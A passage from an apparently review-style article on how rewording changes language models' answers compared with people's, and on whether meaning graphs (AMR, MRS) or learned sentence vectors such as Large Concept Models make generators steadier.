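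Six of the seven models changed their answers between prompts more often on texts that the three human coders disagreed about. In the seven studies where the coders agreed best, GPT-OSS-20B gave different answers to two randomly chosen prompts on about 4% of the texts the coders agreed on and 17% of the texts they disagreed on. The exception was Mistral 7B, the oldest model, whose answers changed about equally often on both kinds of text (19% and 17%).

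Ambiguous texts explain only part of this instability, however. Of the 700 texts in those studies, the three coders agreed on 565 and disagreed on 135. GPT-OSS-20B changed its answer on about 23 (4.1%) of the texts they agreed on and about 22 (16.5%) of the texts they disagreed on. So roughly half of its changes were on texts that all three coders had read the same way. Some of those changes may be justified, because a prompt without the classification rules contains less information than one with them.

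For one study, Nakamura and colleagues also wrote clearer instructions. Chance-corrected agreement among the human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also agreed better with people. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse, perhaps because the new instructions were longer and more complex. It makes sense to check whether people can answer a question consistently before blaming a model for inconsistent answers.

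### Wording changes people's answers too

The best-known example of a wording effect in people is the disease problem, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. An outbreak will probably kill 600 people, and participants choose between two programmes. One will save 200 people for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second group sees the same options described by the number of deaths, so the certain option is that 400 people will die.

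According to *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, 72% of the original participants chose the certain option when the problem described lives saved, compared with 22% of those who read a version describing deaths. If the two groups were otherwise comparable, at least half of the participants would have chosen differently with the other wording. The effect was smaller but still large in the *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset*, which covers 42 countries, with 66% choosing the certain option in one version and 37% in the other.

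A person can understand a sentence and still change their answer when it is reworded. Otherwise, these results would show that most people don't understand simple sentences about life and death, which hardly anyone would accept. One could reply that the two versions aren't paraphrases. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* describes an experiment by Druckman in which the certain option stated both that 200 people would be saved and that 400 would die, and the framing effect disappeared. The reason is unclear. Participants who read only about the survivors may not have thought about the deaths, or they may have taken "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. But if a difference in meaning between the two versions can excuse people's changed answers, it should be able to excuse models' changed answers too.

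Small changes in the wording of a survey question can also change people's answers. Americans have often expressed more support for spending on "assistance for the poor" than on "welfare", although the two terms can refer to the same programmes. But when YouGov, a polling company, asked half its respondents about "welfare" and half about "assistance", it found no significant difference in their answers.

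Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, compared such effects in people and models. They took questions from American opinion surveys and changed them in five ways that tend to shift people's answers, such as adding "wouldn't you agree" or reversing the order of the options. They also misspelt the questions in three ways they expected people to ignore. Nine models, all based on Llama 2 or GPT-3.5, answered every version 50 times.

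The table shows some of the average changes, which appear to be in percentage points because some changes in the full results are larger than 50, the number of answers per question. A positive number in the first two columns means the model shifted in the same direction as people do. People agree more with a leading question, and they are more willing to say that something should not be allowed than that it should be forbidden. The last column shows how scrambling the letters inside words changed the share of answers that chose the first option.

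| Model | Leading question | "Forbid" instead of "allow" | Scrambled letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | −11.9 | −55.1 | −5.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | +7.3 | −42.2 | −3.1 (not significant) |
| Llama 2 70B chat | +11.1 | +4.0 (not significant) | −5.3 (not significant) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +5.5 | +25.3 | −28.7 |

No model's answers shifted in the same direction as people's on all five biases. GPT-3.5 Turbo's did on both biases in the table, but scrambled letters changed its answers about five times as much as a leading question did.

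The Llama 2 models' largest negative scores may come mostly from a preference for the first option rather than from attitudes to forbidding things. A model that chose option A every time would answer "Yes" to both versions and score −100. Some of the question pairs also differ in more than the verb. In one pair, one question asks whether advertisers may use facial recognition to see how people react to displays, and the other asks whether to forbid companies from using it to track attendance.

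Tjuatja and colleagues conclude that all nine models, unlike people, reacted to misspellings. The evidence for Llama 2 70B is weak. They report significant effects on three of the five types of question, but their full results show only one significant change in 15 comparisons, about what chance would produce. They also didn't give the misspelt questions to people, relying instead on research showing that people can read words with scrambled letters. That research doesn't prove that people would express the same opinions after reading "Do you thnik that pvarite citziens".

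Assumptions about what people would do can easily be wrong. Webson and Pavlick assumed that people, unlike models, would do badly when given irrelevant or misleading instructions. According to Tjuatja and colleagues, the same researchers later disproved this in an experiment with human participants.

The leading questions are also a problem because, as *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, "wouldn't you agree" contains a negative, which can by itself affect people's answers. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* cites a follow-up with 37,975 question variations, in which models leaned towards "No" in English, whereas people tend to agree. In the benchmarking paper's own tests, some models leaned strongly towards "Yes" and others strongly towards "No".

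Training on human ratings didn't make the models respond to wording more like people do. In Tjuatja and colleagues' experiment, the chat versions of Llama 2 reacted less than the base versions to changes that bias people. But in 23 of the 29 cases where misspellings significantly affected both versions, the chat version changed more. Rewording a question also sways people less when they hold firm opinions, but only two of the nine models showed even a weak version of this pattern.

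These models are three years old, so the details may not apply to current ones. Rewording a question tends to shift people's answers in a predictable direction, and the new wording often suggests something different, such as which answer the questioner wants. In these models, by contrast, the direction varied from one model to the next, and misspellings that suggest nothing had a large effect on some of them.

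### What brittleness can still show

Brittleness can still be evidence that a generator's answers depend less than people's do on the meaning that two wordings of a question share. This is probably the case if the question has one clear answer and the generator changes its answer after a particular kind of rewording more often than it does in repeated runs, and more often than competent people do. The conclusion covers only the kind of meaning that the rewording tests. Mistakes after a change from active to passive are evidence about how well the generator tracks who did what to whom, but a typo mostly tests how it handles spelling.

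The strength of the evidence depends on what else could change an answer. Suppose that models which don't represent the roles in a sentence change their answers after 30% of such rewordings, and that models which do represent them change theirs after 10%, because of near ties. Each changed answer then multiplies the odds that the roles are missing by 3, and each unchanged answer multiplies them by about 0.78 (0.7/0.9). Typos might change the answers of both kinds of model equally often, in which case a changed answer would not be evidence that roles are missing.

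The evidence on which rewordings do the most harm is mixed. Romanou and colleagues found that typos and changes of spacing lowered the accuracy of even the largest models they tested by several points, while paraphrases written by a language model did comparatively little harm and sometimes helped. If that is typical, much of the measured brittleness concerns spelling and layout, and is little evidence of whether deep semantics is missing. But Otmakhova and colleagues found that casual style and Singlish did more harm than typos.

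Romanou and colleagues suggest that a paraphrasing model may make questions easier by standardising their language. This could explain the difference between the two studies, because casual style and Singlish move a question further from standard written English.

Sentence structure may also matter more than vocabulary. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reworded a prompt for labelling texts about investors. Replacing words with synonyms changed the results by 3 percentage points, which was not significant. The version with rearranged clauses differed from the other wordings by 8 to 28 points. This effect is large but comes from a single prompt.

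The most convincing evidence of missing semantics would be a model that gets a clear question wrong when only the structure of a sentence changes. The coreference test by Otmakhova and colleagues comes close. Changing a sentence to the passive changed whether GPT-4o answered correctly far more often than typos did, which is fairly good evidence that GPT-4o has a weak grasp of who does what to whom on this task. For GPT-5, the difference was too small to mean much with about 100 items, so the test gives little reason to doubt its grasp of these roles.

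Even for GPT-4o, this explanation would be less likely if people changed their answers just as often when given the same active and passive sentences, or if the errors occurred only on sentences where people also disagree about the pronoun. Researchers could also test it by finding the part of the hidden state that records who did what to whom and copying only that part from the active version into the passive one. If the answer stayed wrong, missing role information would be an unlikely cause of the error. If the answer became right, the model had probably failed to work out the roles from the passive sentence.

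## Meaning graphs as features for generation

If rewording a sentence makes a generator mix up who did what to whom, one remedy is to have a program called a parser convert the input into an explicit structure of meaning, and to generate the text from that structure. The hope is that paraphrases will get the same structure, and so the same output if the generator receives nothing else. The idea is old; according to Song, Gildea and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Neural Machine Translation using AMR*, semantic representations formed the core of the earliest symbolic translation systems.

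### From role labels to graphs

Semantic role labels, the simplest such structure, mark the part each participant plays in the event a verb describes. Marcheggiani, Bastings and Titov (2018), in *Exploiting Semantics in Neural Machine Translation with Graph Convolutional Networks*, use the example of John giving his wife a present. John gets the label A0 (the giver), the present A1 (the thing given) and the wife A2 (the receiver). The labels are the same whether John "gave his wife a present" or "gave a present to his wife". But they only connect verbs with their participants, so they don't record that the woman is John's wife.

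Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) puts the whole sentence into one graph. Banarescu, Bonial and colleagues (2013), in *Abstract Meaning Representation for Sembanking*, write the graph for "The boy wants to go" like this:

```
(w / want-01
   :arg0 (b / boy)
   :arg1 (g / go-01
            :arg0 b))
```

The letters w, b and g name the wanting, the boy and the going. The "01" identifies one sense of a verb in PropBank, a dictionary of verb senses and their roles. The boy is arg0 of the wanting because he is the one who wants, and the going is arg1 because it is what he wants. The b in the last line shows that the boy is also the one who would go, which readers of the English sentence have to infer.

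"The boy does want to go" should get the same graph, since AMR doesn't represent the auxiliary "does". Larger rewordings can share a graph too. Banarescu and colleagues give one graph to "The man described the mission as a disaster" and "As the man described it, the mission was a disaster". They also give one graph to "The girl adjusted the machine" and "The girl made adjustments to the machine".

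AMR is less stable when the vocabulary changes. Its concepts are mostly English words and PropBank verb senses, so "film" and "movie" remain different concepts. Banarescu and colleagues say that it doesn't merge "US" with "United States" either. *Semantic Graphs*, a set of lecture slides, lists six sentences with the same logical meaning, from "The boy wants the girl to believe him" to "The boy is desirous of the girl believing him". AMR can give all six the same graph only if annotators treat wanting and desiring as one concept.

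Discourse representation structures can cover several sentences. For "A guest arrived. She was tired," the structure lists one individual, x, and three conditions: x is a guest, x arrived and x was tired. AMR would give each sentence its own graph, and the second graph would not show that "she" is the guest.

### What AMR drops and MRS keeps

AMR omits tense, articles and the difference between singular and plural. "A boy wanted to go" and "The boys want to go" therefore get the same graph as "The boy wants to go", although a translator would have to translate each one differently. The graph also doesn't record whether an event happened. It gives the boy's going the same status as his wanting to go, even though he may never go.

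AMR also represents quantifiers poorly. It has no universal quantifier and attaches words like "all" to a noun as if they were adjectives, so it can't distinguish the two readings of "Everyone in this office speaks two languages" (everyone speaks the same two, or different people may speak different pairs).

Minimal Recursion Semantics (MRS) keeps this information. Copestake, Flickinger and colleagues (2005), in *Minimal Recursion Semantics*, start from a simple list of the statements in a sentence. For "Every white horse is old" the list would be

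every(x), horse(x), old(x), white(x)

But "Every old horse is white" produces the same list. MRS solves this by giving each statement a label and telling "every" which labels belong to its two parts:

- Every white horse is old: h0: every(x, h1, h2), h1: white(x), h1: horse(x), h2: old(x)
- Every old horse is white: h0: every(x, h1, h2), h1: old(x), h1: horse(x), h2: white(x)

The statements labelled h1 identify the things the sentence is about, and those labelled h2 describe what is true of them. MRS can also leave some of these links open, so a parser doesn't have to choose between the two readings of the sentence about languages. This is convenient for translation, because the translated sentence can usually keep the same ambiguity.

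*Neural Text Generation from Rich Semantic Representations* (Hajdik, Buys and colleagues, 2019) uses a graph version of MRS that records tense, number and articles. "Kim sees a boy" and "Kim saw the boys" therefore have different graphs in MRS, but the same graph in AMR.

| Information in the sentence | Role labels | AMR | MRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who did what to whom | yes | yes | yes |
| Relations that involve no verb, such as whose wife | no | yes | yes |
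| Tense, number and articles | no | no | yes |
| Scope of "every" and similar words | no | mostly not | yes, or left open |

The extra detail makes MRS less stable across paraphrases. MRS is designed to capture what every part of the wording contributes, so it is likely to assign different graphs to some paraphrases that share a single AMR graph, such as "adjusted" and "made adjustments to".

### Generating and translating with graphs

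Hajdik and colleagues trained a recurrent network to turn MRS graphs back into English sentences. They scored it with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text, in this case the original sentence. Training on about 72,000 sentences with graphs that people had checked gave a score of 66.11. Adding about 900,000 newspaper sentences with graphs produced by a parser raised the score to 77.17. A generator based on hand-written grammar rules could handle 78% of the sentences. It scored 62.05 on those, while the best network scored 79.15 on the same sentences.

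When the researchers removed tense, number and all similar details from the graphs, the score of a model trained only on the checked sentences fell from 72.06 to 59.37. Restoring just tense and number raised it to 67.34, recovering nearly two thirds of the loss.

On a standard set of AMR sentences, the MRS generator scored 75.8 and an earlier AMR generator scored 33.8. The comparison favors MRS because its score excludes the roughly 20% of sentences that its parser failed on, while the AMR score covers every sentence. Without the details that AMR lacks, the MRS generator still scored 63.6.

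BLEU rewards recovering the original wording, which is an odd goal for a method meant to reduce brittleness. The best model reproduced 32% of the sentences exactly. If a generator can recover the different wordings of two paraphrases from their graphs, the graphs must differ, so they can also lead to different answers in another task. Hajdik and colleagues checked errors by hand and found that 47% of the differences were harmless, such as "I would" for "I'd", but they didn't test whether paraphrases receive similar graphs.

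In translation, by contrast, two systems kept the sentence as input and added a graph. In the system by Marcheggiani and colleagues, a network updates each word's vector using the words linked to it by a role, and a learned weight can reduce the influence of doubtful links. In the system by Song and colleagues, one network encodes the sentence, another passes information along the edges of its AMR graph, and the decoder can use both. The table shows BLEU for English to German.

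| Added structure | Training data | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role labels (Marcheggiani and colleagues) | 226,000 sentence pairs | 14.9 | 15.6 |
| Role labels (Marcheggiani and colleagues) | over 4 million pairs | 23.3 | 24.5 |
| AMR (Song and colleagues) | 226,000 pairs | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| AMR (Song and colleagues) | over 4 million pairs | 23.7 | 25.5 |

The baselines in the table are recurrent networks. Song and colleagues also trained a small transformer on the larger dataset, and it scored 25.1 without a graph, so using a better network gave most of the improvement that AMR did.

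There is some evidence that the gains are in conveying meaning. A German speaker compared 100 pairs of translations for how well they conveyed who did what to whom, and preferred the AMR system's in 46 pairs and the baseline's in 23, with 31 ties. In one pair, the baseline wrote that scientists had bred themselves, while the AMR system correctly wrote that they had bred worms. But the AMR system translated "come across" too literally in a sentence about police coming across refugees.

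Neither team tested stability. Marcheggiani and colleagues state that they used only BLEU, and Song and colleagues added other measures of quality. Either team could have made small edits to the source sentences and compared the translations, as Fadaee and Monz later did. The graphs might not have helped, because a system that still takes the sentence as input can change its output when the wording changes, even if the graph stays the same.

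### Graphs in the prompts of large language models

These translation systems learned to use graphs in training. Someone who uses a finished language model usually has to write the graph out as text in the prompt. Song and colleagues had already found that turning the graph into text loses much of the benefit. When their network read the AMR graph as a string of symbols, its BLEU score on the larger dataset was 24.0 instead of 25.5.

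Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Role of Semantic Representations in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain why a graph may be good in theory and useless in practice. Earlier researchers could choose a representation and then train a network to suit it. With a fixed model h, the best way g of representing an input x is the one that minimises

average error between h(g(x)) and the right answer

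and a model trained mostly on ordinary text may simply do better with ordinary text. To test this, they gave GPT-4 each input with and without an automatically produced AMR graph. "Helped" in the table means that a wrong answer became right or, for translation, that the score rose.

| Task | Score without AMR | Change with AMR | Examples helped | Examples hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising paraphrases | 78.25 | −3.04 | 16% | 20% |
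| Translation | 27.52 | −0.83 | 16% | 21% |
| Naming logical fallacies | 55.61 | −0.49 | 2% | 2% |
| Extracting events from medical papers | 39.65 | −3.87 | 5% | 12% |
| Writing database queries | 43.78 | +0.61 | 5% | 4% |

Although the average changes were small, adding the graph switched the answer between right and wrong in 37% of cases on the paraphrase questions. A correct AMR graph only restates the text, so adding one nearly preserves the input's meaning. By that standard, the switches show brittleness that the graph did not fix. However, errors in the graphs may have caused some of them.

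GPT-4 could read the graphs well. In 50 paraphrase questions that the researchers checked by hand, it listed the similarities and differences between the two graphs with an F1 score of 97%. But its final answer agreed with its own list only 80% of the time. Better parsing might therefore not help much. When the task was to find names in 131 sentences, hand-made graphs improved the score by 0.03 points and automatically parsed ones by 1.91, but the difference was not significant.

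Idioms caused particular trouble. In the AMR graph for "Her swan song disappointed her fans", "swan" simply modifies "song", so the graph looks more like the one for "Her bird song" than the one for "Her final performance", which is the intended meaning. On two sets of paraphrase questions with slang, adding AMR lowered the scores by 6.6 and 8.8 points.

Raut, Zhu and Pacheco (2025), in *Can LLMs Interpret and Leverage Structured Linguistic Representations?*, tried the same idea with three small open models. They report that graphs tend to lower performance on short inputs but can improve it on long ones, especially dialogues. The scores below use different measures, so only the two numbers in the same row are comparable.

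| Task and model | Text only | Text and AMR |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising dialogues, no worked examples (Llama 3.1 8B) | 66 | 76 |
| Summarising dialogues, after fine-tuning (Llama 3.1 8B) | 75 | 76 |
| Questions about a passage, three examples (Llama 3.1 8B) | 59 | 52 |
| Entailment, no examples (Phi-3) | 27 | 39 |

The best result for graphs, a ten-point gain in summaries, may have little to do with meaning. Raut and colleagues cut every response off at the first line break. This would remove the summary from any response that began with "Here is a summary:" on a separate line, and adding a graph to the prompt could change how the response begins. After fine-tuning, which would teach the model the expected format, the gain was only one point. With worked examples in the prompt, the confidence intervals for prompts with and without graphs overlapped. Phi-3 and Mistral 7B showed no similar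 gain.

Phi-3's improvement on entailment is doubtful for a similar reason. Without a graph it scored 27, below the roughly 33 expected from random guessing among the three labels, which suggests that its answers weren't in the expected form. With five examples and no graph, it scored 82.

Raut and colleagues also gave the models only the graph, the one arrangement that would guarantee the same output for paraphrases with the same graph. With three examples, Llama 3.1 scored 48 on the questions about a passage, compared with 59 when given the text. Its score fell to 26 with five examples, and a drop after adding examples is itself a sign of instability.

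Neither Jin and colleagues nor Raut and colleagues reworded the inputs to see whether graphs made the answers steadier. The models they tested are all more than two years old. Newer models can probably use graphs better, but they also need less help with plain text.

### Whether a graph can make a generator steadier

A graph can stabilise the output only if the parser is stable. The parsers in both these studies are neural networks, so a misspelling that splits "doctor" into unfamiliar tokens may change the graph the generator receives. The parser used for Hajdik and colleagues' data has a hand-written grammar instead, but it could not analyse about 10% of newspaper sentences and would probably fail more often on casual messages.

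Smatch, the usual measure of a parser's accuracy, breaks graphs into single facts and calculates an F-score from the facts two graphs share. The graph for "The boy wants to go" contains six facts, three that name its concepts and three that connect them. A parser that missed only the connection between "boy" and "go" would have a precision of 5/5, a recall of 5/6 and a Smatch score of 0.91, even though its graph wouldn't show who would go.

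Jin and colleagues' parser scores about 0.83. If each fact in a graph of 20 facts had an independent 83% chance of being right, the whole graph would be right only 2% of the time (0.83²⁰). Real errors cluster, so the true share is higher, but two paraphrases will often get different graphs because the parser makes different mistakes on them.

People aren't consistent either. When newly trained annotators wrote graphs for the same 382 sentences from the web, their agreement was only 0.71, and it would presumably have been no higher if they had worked from paraphrases. Comparing a parser's graphs for paraphrases with its graphs for sentences that differ in meaning would be an easy, direct test of the parser, and it seems sensible to do this before building a generator on top of it.

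Even with a perfect parser, a generator given only an AMR graph lacks the tense and exact wording that some requests depend on. Giving it the text as well solves this, but then its answer can depend on the wording again. MRS is a compromise that keeps tense and number but discards some of the wording.

Coverage is also thin, especially outside English. Banarescu and colleagues describe AMR as "heavily biased towards English", and the grammar that Hajdik and colleagues used covers only English. Even for English, the main AMR collection contains only 59,255 sentences, according to *Download Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR)*, a web page from the Information Sciences Institute, which helped develop AMR. Banarescu and colleagues report that a full sentence takes an annotator 7 to 10 minutes, so annotating a collection of this size would take roughly 7,000 to 10,000 hours for each new language.

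The best reason to use a graph is that people can read it. If a parser swaps the nurse and the doctor, anyone who knows the notation can see the mistake and swap the labels back, whereas nobody can find it in a hidden state of several thousand numbers. Correcting a graph takes 1 to 3 minutes, which would be reasonable for a medicine leaflet that a company has to publish in many languages, but too slow for a chat.

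Correcting a meaning graph helps only if the generator relies on the graph. In a test on *The Little Prince*, Song and colleagues' system scored 15.6 without graphs, 16.8 with automatic graphs and 17.5 with hand-made ones, so better graphs led to better translations. Whether the graphs were hand-made or automatic made no clear difference to GPT-4, which had not been trained to depend on them.

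## Learned sentence-level representations

A network can also learn to give paraphrases the same features, so nobody has to design a notation or annotate graphs. An encoder compresses a whole sentence into one vector, and the generator works from that vector instead of from separate tokens. If "The hotel was full" and "Every room was taken" had the same vector, a generator that received nothing else would have to respond to them alike. The hard part is finding a training objective that gives these two sentences similar vectors but gives "The hotel was not full" a clearly different one.

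### Sentence autoencoders

An autoencoder learns sentence vectors by training an encoder to turn a sentence x into a vector z and a decoder to reconstruct x from z alone, minimising −ln p(x | z). The vector therefore has to preserve the exact wording. This works against stability, because if two paraphrases had the same vector, the decoder couldn't recover both.

The loss also doesn't control where the vectors lie. In *Adversarial Feature Matching for Text Generation*, Zhang, Gan and colleagues (2017) point out that real sentences usually occupy a small part of the space, and that most other points decode to nonsense. The decoder has had no training on those points, and an unusual paraphrase could land on one of them.

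A variational autoencoder tries to close them. Its encoder gives a mean μ and a spread σ for each number in the vector, and the decoder receives a random draw from that range. The loss is

loss = average of −ln p(x | z) over the draws + sum of ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) over the numbers in z

The penalty is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and it grows when a sentence's range is far from the centre or very narrow. With μ = 3 and σ = 0.1, for example, it is about 6.3. Training therefore packs the sentences around the centre, and every likely draw from a sentence's range has to decode to that sentence. But the encoder can avoid the penalty by using μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every sentence. The vector then contains no information about the sentence, and the decoder writes fluent text without it. Such a system would be perfectly stable but insensitive to meaning. Zhang and colleagues took a common precaution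 against this by raising the penalty gradually during training.

Their own system, TextGAN, uses feature matching instead. A generator writes sentences from random vectors, while a second network computes features of real and generated sentences and looks for features that differ. The generator learns to reduce

‖ average of φ(f) over real sentences − average of φ(f) over generated sentences ‖²

where f is a sentence's list of 900 features and φ expands that list so that the averages also reflect how the features vary together. Because the features of the generated sentences have to vary as much as those of real ones, the generator is less likely to write the same sentence for many different vectors. The second network must also recover the random vector from the generated sentence, which keeps its features informative.

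Zhang and colleagues decoded 320 random vectors with each system and checked whether the resulting word sequences occurred in real sentences. For sequences of up to two words, BLEU scores (on a scale from 0 to 1) were 0.39 for an ordinary autoencoder, 0.54 for a variational one and 0.83 for TextGAN. For sequences of up to four words, they were only 0.01, 0.02 and 0.13. The gaps had become smaller but remained.

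Zhang and colleagues also decoded points along a straight line between two vectors. One end gave a sentence about applying novel approaches to modelling tasks, and the other gave "i believe i'm going to get out". The first few steps changed only a word or two. Then a single step changed the output from "the methods have been different related tasks" to a sentence about "the guy". The researchers acknowledge that wording and structure changed dramatically in some regions.

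Some jumps are unavoidable because a vector can change by any amount, while a text must change by at least one character. A line between the vectors of two different sentences must therefore cross a point where the decoder switches its output. A switch from "film" to "movie" would be harmless, but nothing in these objectives ensures that switches preserve meaning, so a rewording that moves the vector across just one of them can change the output's meaning.

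### What denoising treats as similar

A denoising autoencoder has to reconstruct a sentence from a damaged copy, such as one with some words deleted. *Educating Text Autoencoders* (Shen et al., 2020) explains why this encourages similar sentences to have nearby vectors. An ordinary autoencoder with a flexible enough encoder and decoder can achieve the same loss however its sentence vectors are arranged. With denoising, "The hotel has a pool" and "The hotel has a bar" can both lose their last word and become "The hotel has a". The encoder gives that fragment one vector, from which the decoder has to make both originals likely. If the decoder's output changes only gradually as the vector moves, this is easiest when the two full sentences have nearby vectors.

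Denoising brings together sentences that have similar words. Deleting words can't turn "The hotel has a pool" into "Guests can swim here", so denoising doesn't bring those two together, but it does bring together opposites that share most of their words. Suppose that training deletes each word with a 30% chance, and that "The drug is safe for children" and "The drug is not safe for children" are equally common. An encoder that receives the version without "not" may have received an intact sentence or the other sentence with "not" deleted, and the second case is 0.3 times as likely as the first. If we ignore other possible originals, the best decoder gives the "not" sentence a probability of 0.3/1.3, or about 23%. Denoising should help with typos and missing words, but for deeper paraphrases the training needs some other evidence of what the sentences mean.

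### Separate vectors for meaning and syntax

Pairs of paraphrases supply such evidence. They also allow a model to keep the wording without mixing it into the meaning, by giving each sentence a meaning vector m and a syntax vector s. If x₁ and x₂ are paraphrases, training can swap their meaning vectors and still require exact reconstruction:

loss = −ln p(x₁ | m(x₂), s(x₁)) − ln p(x₂ | m(x₁), s(x₂))

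The decoder must reconstruct x₁ using the meaning vector of its paraphrase x₂, so the syntax vector s(x₁) must contain whatever is specific to the form of x₁. Additional losses can make the meaning vectors of paraphrases more similar than those of unrelated sentences, and train the syntax vector to predict each word's position.

In *Leveraging Natural Supervision for Language Representation Learning and Generation*, Chen (2022) presents models of this kind as the first neural models to separate a sentence's meaning from its syntax. The tests check whether only the meaning vector matches people's ratings of how similar two sentences are, and whether only the syntax vector finds sentences with similar grammatical structure. The models did best on both kinds of test when they separated meaning from syntax most completely. Chen then used the design to write a sentence with the content of one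 example and the syntax of another.

A generator could be less brittle if it based its answers on the meaning vector m and used the syntax vector s only for style, but m may not record who did what to whom. For "The nurse called the doctor", m could list only a nurse, a doctor and a call, while s records that "nurse" comes first. This sentence could swap meaning vectors with "The doctor was called by the nurse" and both could still be reconstructed perfectly, because each syntax vector puts the words back in order. But m would be the same if the doctor had called the nurse. To prevent this, the training would have to include sentences with exchanged roles and require their meaning vectors to differ.

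### Predicting the next sentence's vector

Researchers at Meta have built a large generator that reads and writes sentence vectors. Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues (2024), in *Large Concept Models*, call each vector a concept and the generator a Large Concept Model, or LCM. They use SONAR, an existing encoder and decoder for 200 languages. To form a sentence's vector, SONAR averages the encoder's outputs for all its tokens, as *Text Simplification with Sentence Embeddings* (2025) explains. *SPARTA* (2025), which uses SONAR to generate paraphrases, gives its training loss as

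loss = translation loss + α × distance loss + β × denoising loss

The translation loss trains the decoder to translate the sentence from its vector. The distance loss pulls the vectors of a sentence and its translation together, and the denoising loss works as described above. Translating is a better guide to meaning than restoring deleted words. A German version of "The drug is not safe for children" needs a negation, so the model is penalized if the vector loses it, whereas the choice between "film" and "movie" makes little difference to the German.

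The LCM splits a text into sentences and converts each into its SONAR vector. A transformer then predicts the next vector from the previous ones, and the SONAR decoder turns the prediction into words. The encoder and decoder stay fixed while the transformer is trained.

The simplest version learns to minimise the squared distance between the predicted vector and the real one, which leads it to average the possibilities. Suppose a vector is a single number and the next sentence is equally likely to lie at −1 or 1. Predicting 0 gives a squared error of 1 every time. Predicting 1 gives an error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. The model therefore learns to predict 0, even if no real sentence lies there.

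Barrault and colleagues found signs of this. On a set of short stories, the simple version's predictions were 0.177 from the true next vector on average, compared with 0.233 to 0.240 for their other designs. But the decoder had to replace each in-between vector with an actual sentence, and when they encoded the decoded text again, the distance rose to 0.237, about the same as for the others.

The other designs choose one possibility instead of averaging. Diffusion versions start from random numbers and remove the noise in 40 steps, guided by the preceding sentences. Quantised versions build the vector by adding entries from 64 learned lists. The table compares models with 1.4 to 1.6 billion parameters after further training on story writing. ROUGE-L measures word overlap with a reference story, and an automatic scorer rated coherence from 0 to 1.

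| Model | ROUGE-L | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| LCM, squared distance | 23.7 | 0.48 |
| LCM, diffusion (one network) | 33.4 | 0.97 |
| LCM, diffusion (two networks) | 33.6 | 0.94 |
| LCM, quantised (predicts vectors) | 30.9 | 0.85 |
| LCM, quantised (predicts list entries) | 28.0 | 0.70 |
| Ordinary token model | 34.9 | 0.98 |

Barrault and colleagues then trained a diffusion version with 7 billion parameters on 142 billion sentences. Its summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles scored 36.5 on ROUGE-L, against 35.0 for Llama 3.1 8B and 36.1 for Mistral 7B. A classifier that estimates fluency scored the summaries at 0.77, against 0.97 for both other models. When the diffusion model expanded summaries into longer texts, its fluency score fell to 0.47.

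The results in other languages are the best evidence that SONAR's vectors separate content from wording. The LCM was trained only on English, yet it scored slightly higher than Llama 3.1 8B on news summaries in six languages that both models support (20.2 against 19.7), and it worked for Pashto and Burmese. A translation is an extreme rewording, so a model that can apply what it learned from English vectors to Vietnamese ones must be relying on something the two share. But these scores are averages over different articles, and none of these experiments compares the outputs for two wordings of the same request.

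An LCM is also sensitive to how its input is divided into sentences, a sensitivity that token models lack. It encodes "The pool is closed. The bar is open" as two vectors, but "The pool is closed, but the bar is open" as one. Barrault and colleagues chose a sentence splitter designed to cope with missing punctuation and capitals. They also divided sentences longer than about 200 characters, so adding a few words to a long sentence could change the number of vectors. Diffusion also starts from random numbers, so the output can vary even when the prompt stays the same.

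Later designs reintroduce tokens. AIRI, a Russian research institute, describes the simple LCM as unstable and the diffusion version as no faster than a token model. Its own SONAR-LLM still predicts a sentence vector, but is trained using the probability that the SONAR decoder assigns to the words of the real next sentence. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) adds layers that predict concepts from a fixed set, over a sequence k times shorter than the token sequence. Adding two, six or ten such layers improved average benchmark scores by 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2 points respectively. If each concept covers a fixed number of tokens, a typo that splits one word in two would shift the boundaries of every later concept, so this design could make the model more brittle.

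### What a sentence vector can lose

Barrault and colleagues did test how well their vectors withstand small changes. They scaled the numbers in each vector to a standard range and mixed in noise:

noisy vector = √(1 − α) × vector + √α × random noise

They decoded the result and measured its similarity to the original sentence, both by shared words and with a separate embedding model. A sentence's fragility is the negative of the average similarity, so it is high when noise easily changes the text. They tested 50 million pieces of text at nine noise levels, from α = 0.1 to 0.9.

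Longer sentences were more fragile, and the researchers consider those above 250 characters extremely challenging. The most fragile 5% typically contained web links, references, identification codes, numbers or a mixture of languages. An approximate answer is useless for such details, since a booking number with one wrong digit no longer identifies the right booking.

This experiment shows how the text changes when a vector moves, but not how far a rewording moves the vector, and brittleness depends on both. The noise is also random, whereas real rewordings may move the vector in particular directions. A direct test would encode pairs of paraphrases and pairs of sentences that differ by a "not" or a number, then compare the decoded texts and the distances between the vectors in each pair.

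Training the decoder on noisy vectors made it more robust and raised its BLEU score for reconstructing web text from 75.7 to 87.5 out of 100. Such accurate reconstruction counts against the idea that paraphrases share a vector. SONAR's vectors must still contain much of the wording, so the LCM can still respond to changes in it.

The vectors have enough capacity to keep details, but the training doesn't use it to protect every digit. In the quantised version, each of the 64 entries comes from a list of 8,192, which takes 13 bits to specify, so a sentence has 832 bits. Storing 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 exactly takes only about 300 bits. Yet with the original decoder, the quantised vectors gave only about 70% of the reconstruction score of the full ones.

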